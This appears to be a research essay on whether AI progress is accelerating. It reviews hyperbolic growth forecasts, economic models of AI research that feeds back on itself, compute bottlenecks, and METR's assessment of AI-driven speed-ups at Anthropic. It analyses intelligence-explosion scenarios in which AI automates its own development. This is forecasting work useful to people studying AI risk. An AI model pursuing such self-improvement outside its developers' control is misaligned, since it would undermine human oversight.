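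Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Prices of information goods had fallen quickly, but people had not increased their purchases enough to raise those goods' share of spending in the way the hypothesis requires. Productivity growth was not accelerating either. Capital's share of income had risen, as the hypothesis predicts, but so slowly that any singularity would still be many decades away at that pace.

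These tests improve on the population and output curves by examining the mechanism as well as the trend. They can still miss a change that has only just begun, and Nordhaus's data end before the recent AI boom. Someone would have to repeat the tests with newer data to learn whether spending and incomes have started to shift.

### Faster-than-exponential computing

The evidence of past acceleration is better within a single field of technology. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy and three colleagues examined six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the 19th century. For all six, statistical tests rejected exponential growth in favour of faster-than-exponential growth. The researchers wondered whether such trends could last.

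Each series combines several technologies, such as mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and chips. If each new technology improved exponentially but faster than the one before, the combined series would curve upward much like a smooth acceleration, which is Hanson's ambiguity again.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil used this acceleration to predict that $1,000 would buy about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and that $4,000 would buy about 20,000 trillion in 2019, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. At that rate, computing power per dollar would grow 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling about every ten months.

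Kurzweil's first prediction was correct, since by 2009 graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars could perform a trillion simple calculations per second. His second was far too high. A leading graphics card in 2019 cost around $1,000 and performed about 13 trillion standard calculations per second, so his figure was more than a hundred times too high even after adjusting for inflation. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, it was still a few dozen times too high. Computing kept getting cheaper throughout the decade, but its doubling time did not keep shrinking as Kurzweil had assumed it would.

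The same book contains many predictions about how people would use technology. In 2010 Kurzweil scored 147 of its predictions for 2009 and judged 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, gave the 2009 predictions a much lower score. They later assessed about a hundred of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and rated more than half plainly false.

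The disagreement arises partly because the wording is ambiguous and partly because few people judge their own forecasts harshly. Many of the misses concern people's habits, which faster chips do not directly change. Kurzweil expected that in 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. The hardware forecasts are a more direct test of acceleration.

### Price and the ceiling of science

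Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made the opposite kind of forecast. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he showed that many measures of science had grown exponentially for about three centuries. For example, the number of journals ever founded had risen tenfold every 50 years, a doubling time of 15 years. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever worked are working now. This fraction stays the same for as long as the exponential growth continues, so it isn't evidence that the present is unusual.

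Price argued that the exponential growth of science had to end soon, because another hundredfold increase would leave more scientists than people. He therefore expected science to follow a logistic curve and thought the slowdown had already begun or soon would.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz found in 2021 that the number of scientific publications had not levelled off since Price wrote. They estimated that it had grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the 17th century, doubling every 17 years. Price was more accurate about the share of output that a rich country spends on research. US spending on research and development rose only from about 2.8% of output in 1964 to about 3.4% in the early 2020s. Science still had plenty of room to grow in other countries, especially China. Price showed that growth had a limit, but he had no reliable way to predict when science would approach it.

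### Acceleration as a forecast

The doomsday equation matched nearly 2,000 years of population history and remained accurate for another three decades. A good fit, even to data the researchers had not seen, therefore doesn't guarantee that acceleration will continue. The equation contained only the number of people and the date, so it couldn't represent a change in how many children people wanted. A forecaster who had tracked birth rates would have had reason to abandon the equation while population totals still matched it.

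Forecasts that assume steady growth can also be badly wrong over such long periods. World population was about 595 million in 1700 and, according to Our World in Data, had grown by only about 0.04% a year until then. Continuing at that rate would have produced about 680 million people by 2026, a twelfth of the actual number. Someone in 1700 could have pointed to many centuries of slow growth as evidence that little would change.

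A failed forecast is evidence against the particular feedback it was based on, but it doesn't show that every other feedback is weak. The 2026 date was based on the idea that more people lead to faster population growth, and the evidence against that idea is now overwhelming. If machines began to do the work that a growing population once did, growth could still accelerate from its present rate, but the old curve would be almost useless for predicting when.

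If forecasters excuse every missed date by saying that acceleration will come later, no evidence could count against their claim. They can avoid this by naming the assumption their forecast depends on and the measurement that would show it failing. For von Foerster and his colleagues, that measurement was the population growth rate, which began to fall in 1963.

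## What changes when a technology helps to design its successor?

In von Foerster's equation, the feedback passed through people, and it broke down when families began to have fewer children. A technology that does part of the research itself could create a shorter feedback loop that doesn't depend on births. A better tool shortens the research needed to build the next one, which then arrives sooner and shortens the following round.

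### Shrinking generations

Suppose the first generation of a technology takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes a fixed fraction f of the time the previous one took. The first n generations then take 12(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) months. If f is below 1, the total never exceeds 12/(1 − f) months, however many generations there are.

| Fraction f | Tenth generation takes | Generations finished in five years | Limit for all generations |
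|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 hours | no limit | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 1.6 months | no limit | 60 months |
| 0.9 | 4.6 months | 6 | 120 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 | none |
| 1.1 | 28 months | 4 | none |

A small error in estimating how much a technology speeds up the design of its successor can change the kind of growth in a forecast as well as its size. Suppose the first generation takes one year to develop, and each later generation takes a fixed ratio of the time the previous one took. With ratios of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, a forecaster would have seen six, five or four generations after five years, a difference that a delayed launch could explain. But at 0.9 the model predicts infinitely many generations within the next five years, at 1 the pace never changes, and at 1.1 progress keeps slowing down. If the forecaster estimates the ratio at 0.95, give or take 0.05, the limit could come ten years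 after the start or never.

If each generation doubles the level of the technology, the fraction f equals 2^(−b), where b is the feedback strength in the growth equation. So b is 1 when f is 0.5, 0.15 when f is 0.9, and −0.14 when f is 1.1.

The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to produce each new generation approaches zero. If that time stays fixed, there is no such date, however large the improvements are. Training and testing an AI model take time, so Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle further.

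Suppose that f is 0.5 but no generation can take less than a month. The generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Growth is exponential again after less than two years, but the technology now doubles 12 times a year instead of once. A plan based on the original rate would fail almost as badly as if the limit date had been real.

### Research effort against difficulty

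What determines the fraction? Economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, normally 1 or less, allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at once may not make twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, growth keeps slowing. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles.

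Now suppose AI systems can do the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run is its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, A. Ord follows recent economic work in substituting CA for L, which gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, this is the growth equation from the beginning of the report, with feedback strength b equal to λ − β. Software progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra AI researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before when β is 0.5, and 7% more when β is 0.7. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't include the condition that λ be greater than β.

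Equivalently, the technology is above the threshold when the return to research, λ/β, exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, which makes it easier to estimate than λ and β separately.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

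*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, tested whether progress was becoming more difficult. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the economy, divided by research effort. To measure effort, they divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They examined farming, medicine, computer chips and individual firms, and found that effort had risen while research productivity had fallen sharply. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

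"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculated that doubling the number of transistors in a given area took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that means each one took some 14% more researchers than the last. If the industry had kept its original number of researchers, and progress had been proportional to that number, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the last, and there would have been about ten by 2014 instead of 21. The exponential trend in chips thus depended partly on exponential growth in the number of researchers, which a chart of transistor density alone would not show.

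Their definition treats equal percentage gains as equal amounts of progress. A team that adds the same number of transistors every year becomes less productive by this measure, even if its work gets no harder. The result is therefore about what it takes to sustain exponential growth, which a forecaster who extrapolates an exponential needs to know.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that improvements can come faster even as each one requires more work, provided more contributors work in parallel and share results so that they don't repeat each other's work. Falling productivity makes acceleration harder but doesn't rule it out. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly effort grows.

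### Computers that design computers

Chip design is a long-running example of a technology that helps to design its successor. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its designers drew the layout by hand. In the same decade, engineers began to simulate circuits on computers before building them. In the 1980s they started to describe in code what a chip should do and let software turn the description into a circuit. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, and engineers could not lay it out without this software, which runs on earlier chips.

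The doubling time for transistor counts barely changed in five decades, though strong feedback should have shortened it as the software took over more of the work. The count doubled about every 2.1 years between the 4004 and Intel's Pentium, which had 3.1 million transistors in 1993. It then doubled about every 2.0 years between the Pentium and Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022 with 80 billion transistors.

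Much of the benefit of better design tools went into handling more complex chips. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number a designer could handle was growing by 21%. At those rates, the work of designing a chip from scratch grows by about 31% a year, even with improving tools. Companies coped by enlarging their teams and reusing parts of old designs.

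Making transistors smaller also depended on light sources, lenses, chemicals and factories, where a faster computer helps less than it does in design. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around a common timetable, so they may have used some of the time that better tools saved to keep to the schedule rather than beat it.

This history is good evidence that feedback can operate for decades without visible acceleration. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because the design tools never replaced the engineers who decided what to build. Every improved chip also had to be manufactured, whereas a company can copy improved AI software to all its machines the day it is finished.

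### The case for a software-driven acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this faster loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They supposed that AI systems could do all the research at an AI company while its stock of chips stayed the same. They compared past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, and argued that efficiency could well more than double each time research effort doubles. In that case, progress would accelerate without any new chips.

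Davidson and Thomas Houlden put numbers on the result in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that full automation would at first speed up research by 2 to 32 times, that the return to research would be between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software efficiency could grow by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. From these ranges they estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

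The range for the return, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes values at which growth slows down, holds steady or speeds up. If progress is proportional to the number of AI researchers, a return of 0.4 makes each doubling of efficiency take 2.8 times as long as the last, so the acceleration ends almost at once. A return of about 1.2, the middle of the range, makes each doubling take 0.89 times as long as the last, and a return of 3.6 makes it take 0.61 times as long.

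Both papers draw heavily on one earlier set of estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so their agreement is not independent support. Those estimates come from years when companies were buying far more computing power. If some of the improvement came from the extra chips rather than the researchers, the true return is lower than estimated.

The model may also understate the effect, because it measures how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips but not how intelligent they are. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, since the same AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent.

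### Can a shortage of computing power stop it?

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If a million AI systems worked as researchers but had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for computing power.

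How much they could achieve depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, a plentiful input largely makes up for a scarce one, and below 1 the scarce input limits the total. A standard formula for research effort, R, with equal weight on labour L and experimental computing power E, is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

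(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of LE.) The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and computing power does not.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 1,000-fold | about 250,000-fold |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort, and the loop stops there.

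Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The price of computing power fell relative to researchers' wages over those years, so changes in the companies' mix of the two indicate how easily one replaces the other. In one version of the economic model, labour and computing power were good substitutes. In another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, they were complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The two results imply opposite forecasts, and a decade of data from four companies is too little to choose between them.

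Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised a different problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that many improvements in training methods help mainly at large scale, although such improvements are usually treated as equally useful for small and large models. By their estimates, software efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. If better methods help only with more computing power, research on a fixed stock of chips would eventually produce methods that nobody could use.

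In reply to the general worry about computing power, Davidson argues that able AI researchers would choose their experiments better and run smaller ones, and that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply to Gundlach's finding in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If computing power stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that suit small models, as university laboratories already do. How much they would find is unknown, because no leading company has had to look for such methods.

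The stock of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this could loosen the bottleneck. This feedback loop is slower than the software one because factories and power supplies take years to build, and it depends on whether the economy can pay for ever larger purchases.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including researchers at METR, try to measure the loop while people still do much of the work. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

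return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from more efficient software

They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which gives a value of 1 for the return to research. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capability index, on which models score about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of the computing power used to train them. They assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more computing power.

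Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that minimum rate roughly doubles research effort. This is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time.

To estimate the actual figure, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when the benefit from AI coding tools was too small to establish. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half. On these figures, AI speeds up research, but the effect fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

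The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs computing power, so a gain on the tasks people do is normally larger than the gain in research as a whole. Both points imply a weaker loop than the calculation suggests. However, an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, and the economists believe recent gains in capability have helped research more than earlier ones did.

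The economists list earlier estimates that can be used to check how much their result depends on the inputs. Estimates of the yearly improvement in software efficiency range from Gundlach's 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for all parts of AI training combined. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The table applies the economists' formula to these figures, still assuming that research effort triples each year. A strength of 1 is the threshold.

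| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Staff 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The strongest loop in the table is more than 20 times as strong as the weakest, and one combination crosses the threshold. That combination pairs the highest estimate of software progress with a survey figure that few people accept at face value. It also assumes that research effort was only tripling, which may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is more than tripling, the return to research is lower than the table assumes.

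In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Acceleration may also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation. A forecaster who saw only the beginning of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of a much larger acceleration.

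### Naam's shortfall

Ramez Naam, whose comparison of METR's chart with OpenAI's records appeared earlier, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the table's scale. The economists' central assumptions give 0.14 if AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive instead of four times, so much of the apparent disagreement could come from how far one trusts researchers' reports of their own productivity.

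Naam's reasons are diminishing returns at every step of AI research and the need for human help. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. If a project required 20 such tasks in a row and any failure ended it, the models would finish about 5% of projects unaided. In real projects, an AI system can notice a mistake and try again, so failures matter less, but the example shows why a high success rate on short tasks does not amount to automated research.

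A company can run many AI systems at once. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps to solve many problems quickly but helps much less with the hardest problems, where the gains diminish fast and may stop. He acknowledges that there are few experiments on this so far.

A test by METR researchers supports him on a small scale. They had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Contributors' answers suggested that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This pattern comes from a single run on a program that people had already spent a long time optimising, so gains may last longer on newer problems.

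The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from easy improvements. According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He thinks both fields contain many overlooked results that a tireless and knowledgeable system can find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam. They estimated their own model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find.

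Naam's figure describes the loop as it was in 2026, and he says he would change his mind if better data contradicted it. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak could stay that way, as the loop in chip design seems to have for 50 years. But if its strength doubled every year, it would cross the threshold in about 2.3 to 3.3 years. Planners therefore need to know how fast the loop is strengthening as well as how strong it is, and nobody has yet measured either well.

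## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should have become faster. But faster progress can have other causes, and even a speed-up that AI caused may not continue. People often cite evidence of faster progress as if it settled both questions. The most detailed evidence on whether progress has sped up, why, and whether it will last comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks in 2026.

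### How a capability index works

No single benchmark can track AI for long. Models score near zero on a hard one for years, then climb quickly and run out of room near 100%. To combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses an equation of the kind that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here p is the model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these values together. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can place an easy old benchmark and a hard new one on the same scale.

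If s is 0.2, a model 10 points below a benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, a model 10 points above it scores 88%, and a model 20 points above it scores 98%. The last step adds only 10 percentage points to the score but is as large a gain in capability as each of the others.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius, so a model with a score of 150 is not twice as capable as one with 75. Only differences mean anything, which is why forecasters look at points gained per year. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to a doubling of METR's task time horizon at 80% success. At that exchange rate:

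| Points per year | Doublings of the horizon per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 7.5 months |
| 15 | 3 | 4 months |
| 30 | 6 | 2 months |

A steady gain in points therefore corresponds to exponential growth, and a lasting rise in points per year bends the trend upward. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives the invented example of an index that gained 15 points a year and then 30, which would mean that the pace had doubled. This reading assumes that a point is worth the same at every level, which is hard to check at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks remain unsolved.

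### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On this evidence, the leading models' rate of improvement rose once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

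Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the speed-up in four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attribute to reasoning models. The first such model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after Epoch's earlier estimate of when the trend broke, but a fitted date can easily be wrong by that much.

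A new training method is enough to explain this speed-up. AI need not have done any of the research behind it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after METR's staff had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi reports that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, the amount of computing power used for training, and staff numbers. They also saw staff surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

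The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

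Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for doubts about what the index measures. The baseline period starts at about the time of the speed-up that Epoch found, so if both findings are right, Anthropic's pace has doubled from a rate that was already high for the industry.

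METR had not expected this. According to the German summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling after seeing the data, but some disagreement remained.

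### How far the estimate moves

The figure depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses the benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
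| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). At 1.1 times the old pace, a year of work produces what used to take about 13 months, a difference nobody would notice without careful measurement. At 2.9 times, a year produces what used to take almost three years.

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, so anyone limited to public models would have seen a weaker trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, whose training finished in July, in August and September, and in September and October. But a few points at the end of a series strongly affect its slope, and outsiders can't run their own tests on these models.

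Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and catching up is a likely reason. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leader by copying known methods. Suppose the industry's best model gains 15 points every year, and one company starts a year 10 points behind and catches up by the end. That company gains 25 points, about 1.7 times the industry's rate, even though the best model improves no faster than before.

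The baseline matters just as much, and METR warns that it may have been unusually low. If the current rate were 30 points a year, it would be double a baseline of 15 but 50% higher than a baseline of 20.

The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in real use. Every method in METR's range gave a figure above 1. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on benchmarks, and a doubling is a reasonable central guess. The evidence for a doubling across the whole industry is much weaker.

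### How much of it comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute grew, but it was already growing before October 2025. Steady growth in compute helps explain a steady gain in points, but compute could have made the line steeper only by growing faster.

Hiring, new data and a research breakthrough are harder to rule out as causes of the acceleration. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that the other causes may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument works well against a single breakthrough, which would cause one jump and then leave the old rate in place, but less well against a company that keeps hiring faster or running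 more experiments. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra pace, and Anthropic's pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would then be speeding up its progress by a factor of about 1.7. That factor would be about 1.2 with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total speedup, and about 2.1 with the upper figure of 3.

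Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had written a report of about 100 pages, and its agreement with Anthropic let the company redact anything that was not already public. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

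Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a real drawback of openness, but the redactions mean that an important claim depends on one group's reading of data that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Zvi takes METR to be hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published case, which may be true, but readers cannot confirm it.

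### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

According to Infobae, METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. For example, if a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, a week's work still takes 54% of a week, so the researcher is less than twice as productive overall.

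Extreme answers can also strongly affect an average. An earlier group of heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2x but a mean of over 3x, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

Estimates from outside the company are lower. METR's *Featured Research* expresses doubt about even the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in the survey mentioned earlier. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later.

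Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies a gain of more than 2 times for the average researcher under standard economic assumptions, though others at METR disagree. In one common economic formula, if coding counts for a third of research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles research output, since 8 to the power of one-third is 2. Kwa's conclusion depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, the gain is smaller.

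### The developer trial

The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster.

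The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is now only of historical interest. The gap between people's impressions and the measured times is still relevant, because better tools don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

METR collected more data for a follow-up, described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It thought programmers had probably become faster with AI by then, but the trial had become hard to run. Some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, which makes the measured benefit too small. A trial that requires people to work without AI becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful.

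### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The company says it used its own models to rate the work.

The share of the work that Claude does doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the work they lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, though they also described signs that its independent contributions would soon matter more.

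Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's index and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Starting from 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August 2026, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 50% in October 2026. An exponential passes 100% in November 2026, which is impossible. Two observations aren't enough to choose between these curves, and the work people still do is probably the hardest to hand over to Claude.

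### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam's November 2026 analysis is the most direct challenge to the idea that benchmark scores reflect progress in research. He used records of how often AI agents succeed on real tasks inside companies. The agents could reach 80% success on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for faulty tools and unclear or impossible tasks.

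Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's chart were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high. Some of the gap arises because METR defines task length by how long a generally skilled person takes, while someone who knows the particular field or program can be up to ten times as fast. Even if that explained a full factor of ten, the estimates would still be about four times too high for Google and about three times too high for OpenAI.

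Benchmark tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, they are self-contained, well defined and easy to check. METR's *Notes* describe a test of this difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks graded by automatic tests. The programs' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so its doubled pace may not extend to research that depends on judgement.

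However, AI's progress could still be accelerating even if it performs worse on real tasks than on benchmarks. If real tasks were always 33 times harder for AI than benchmark tasks, its progress on them would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, but it would accelerate in the same way. Naam's stronger argument is that the gap has been widening at OpenAI, but the earlier calculation from OpenAI's records showed that the trend looks slow at 80% success and fast at 50%. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

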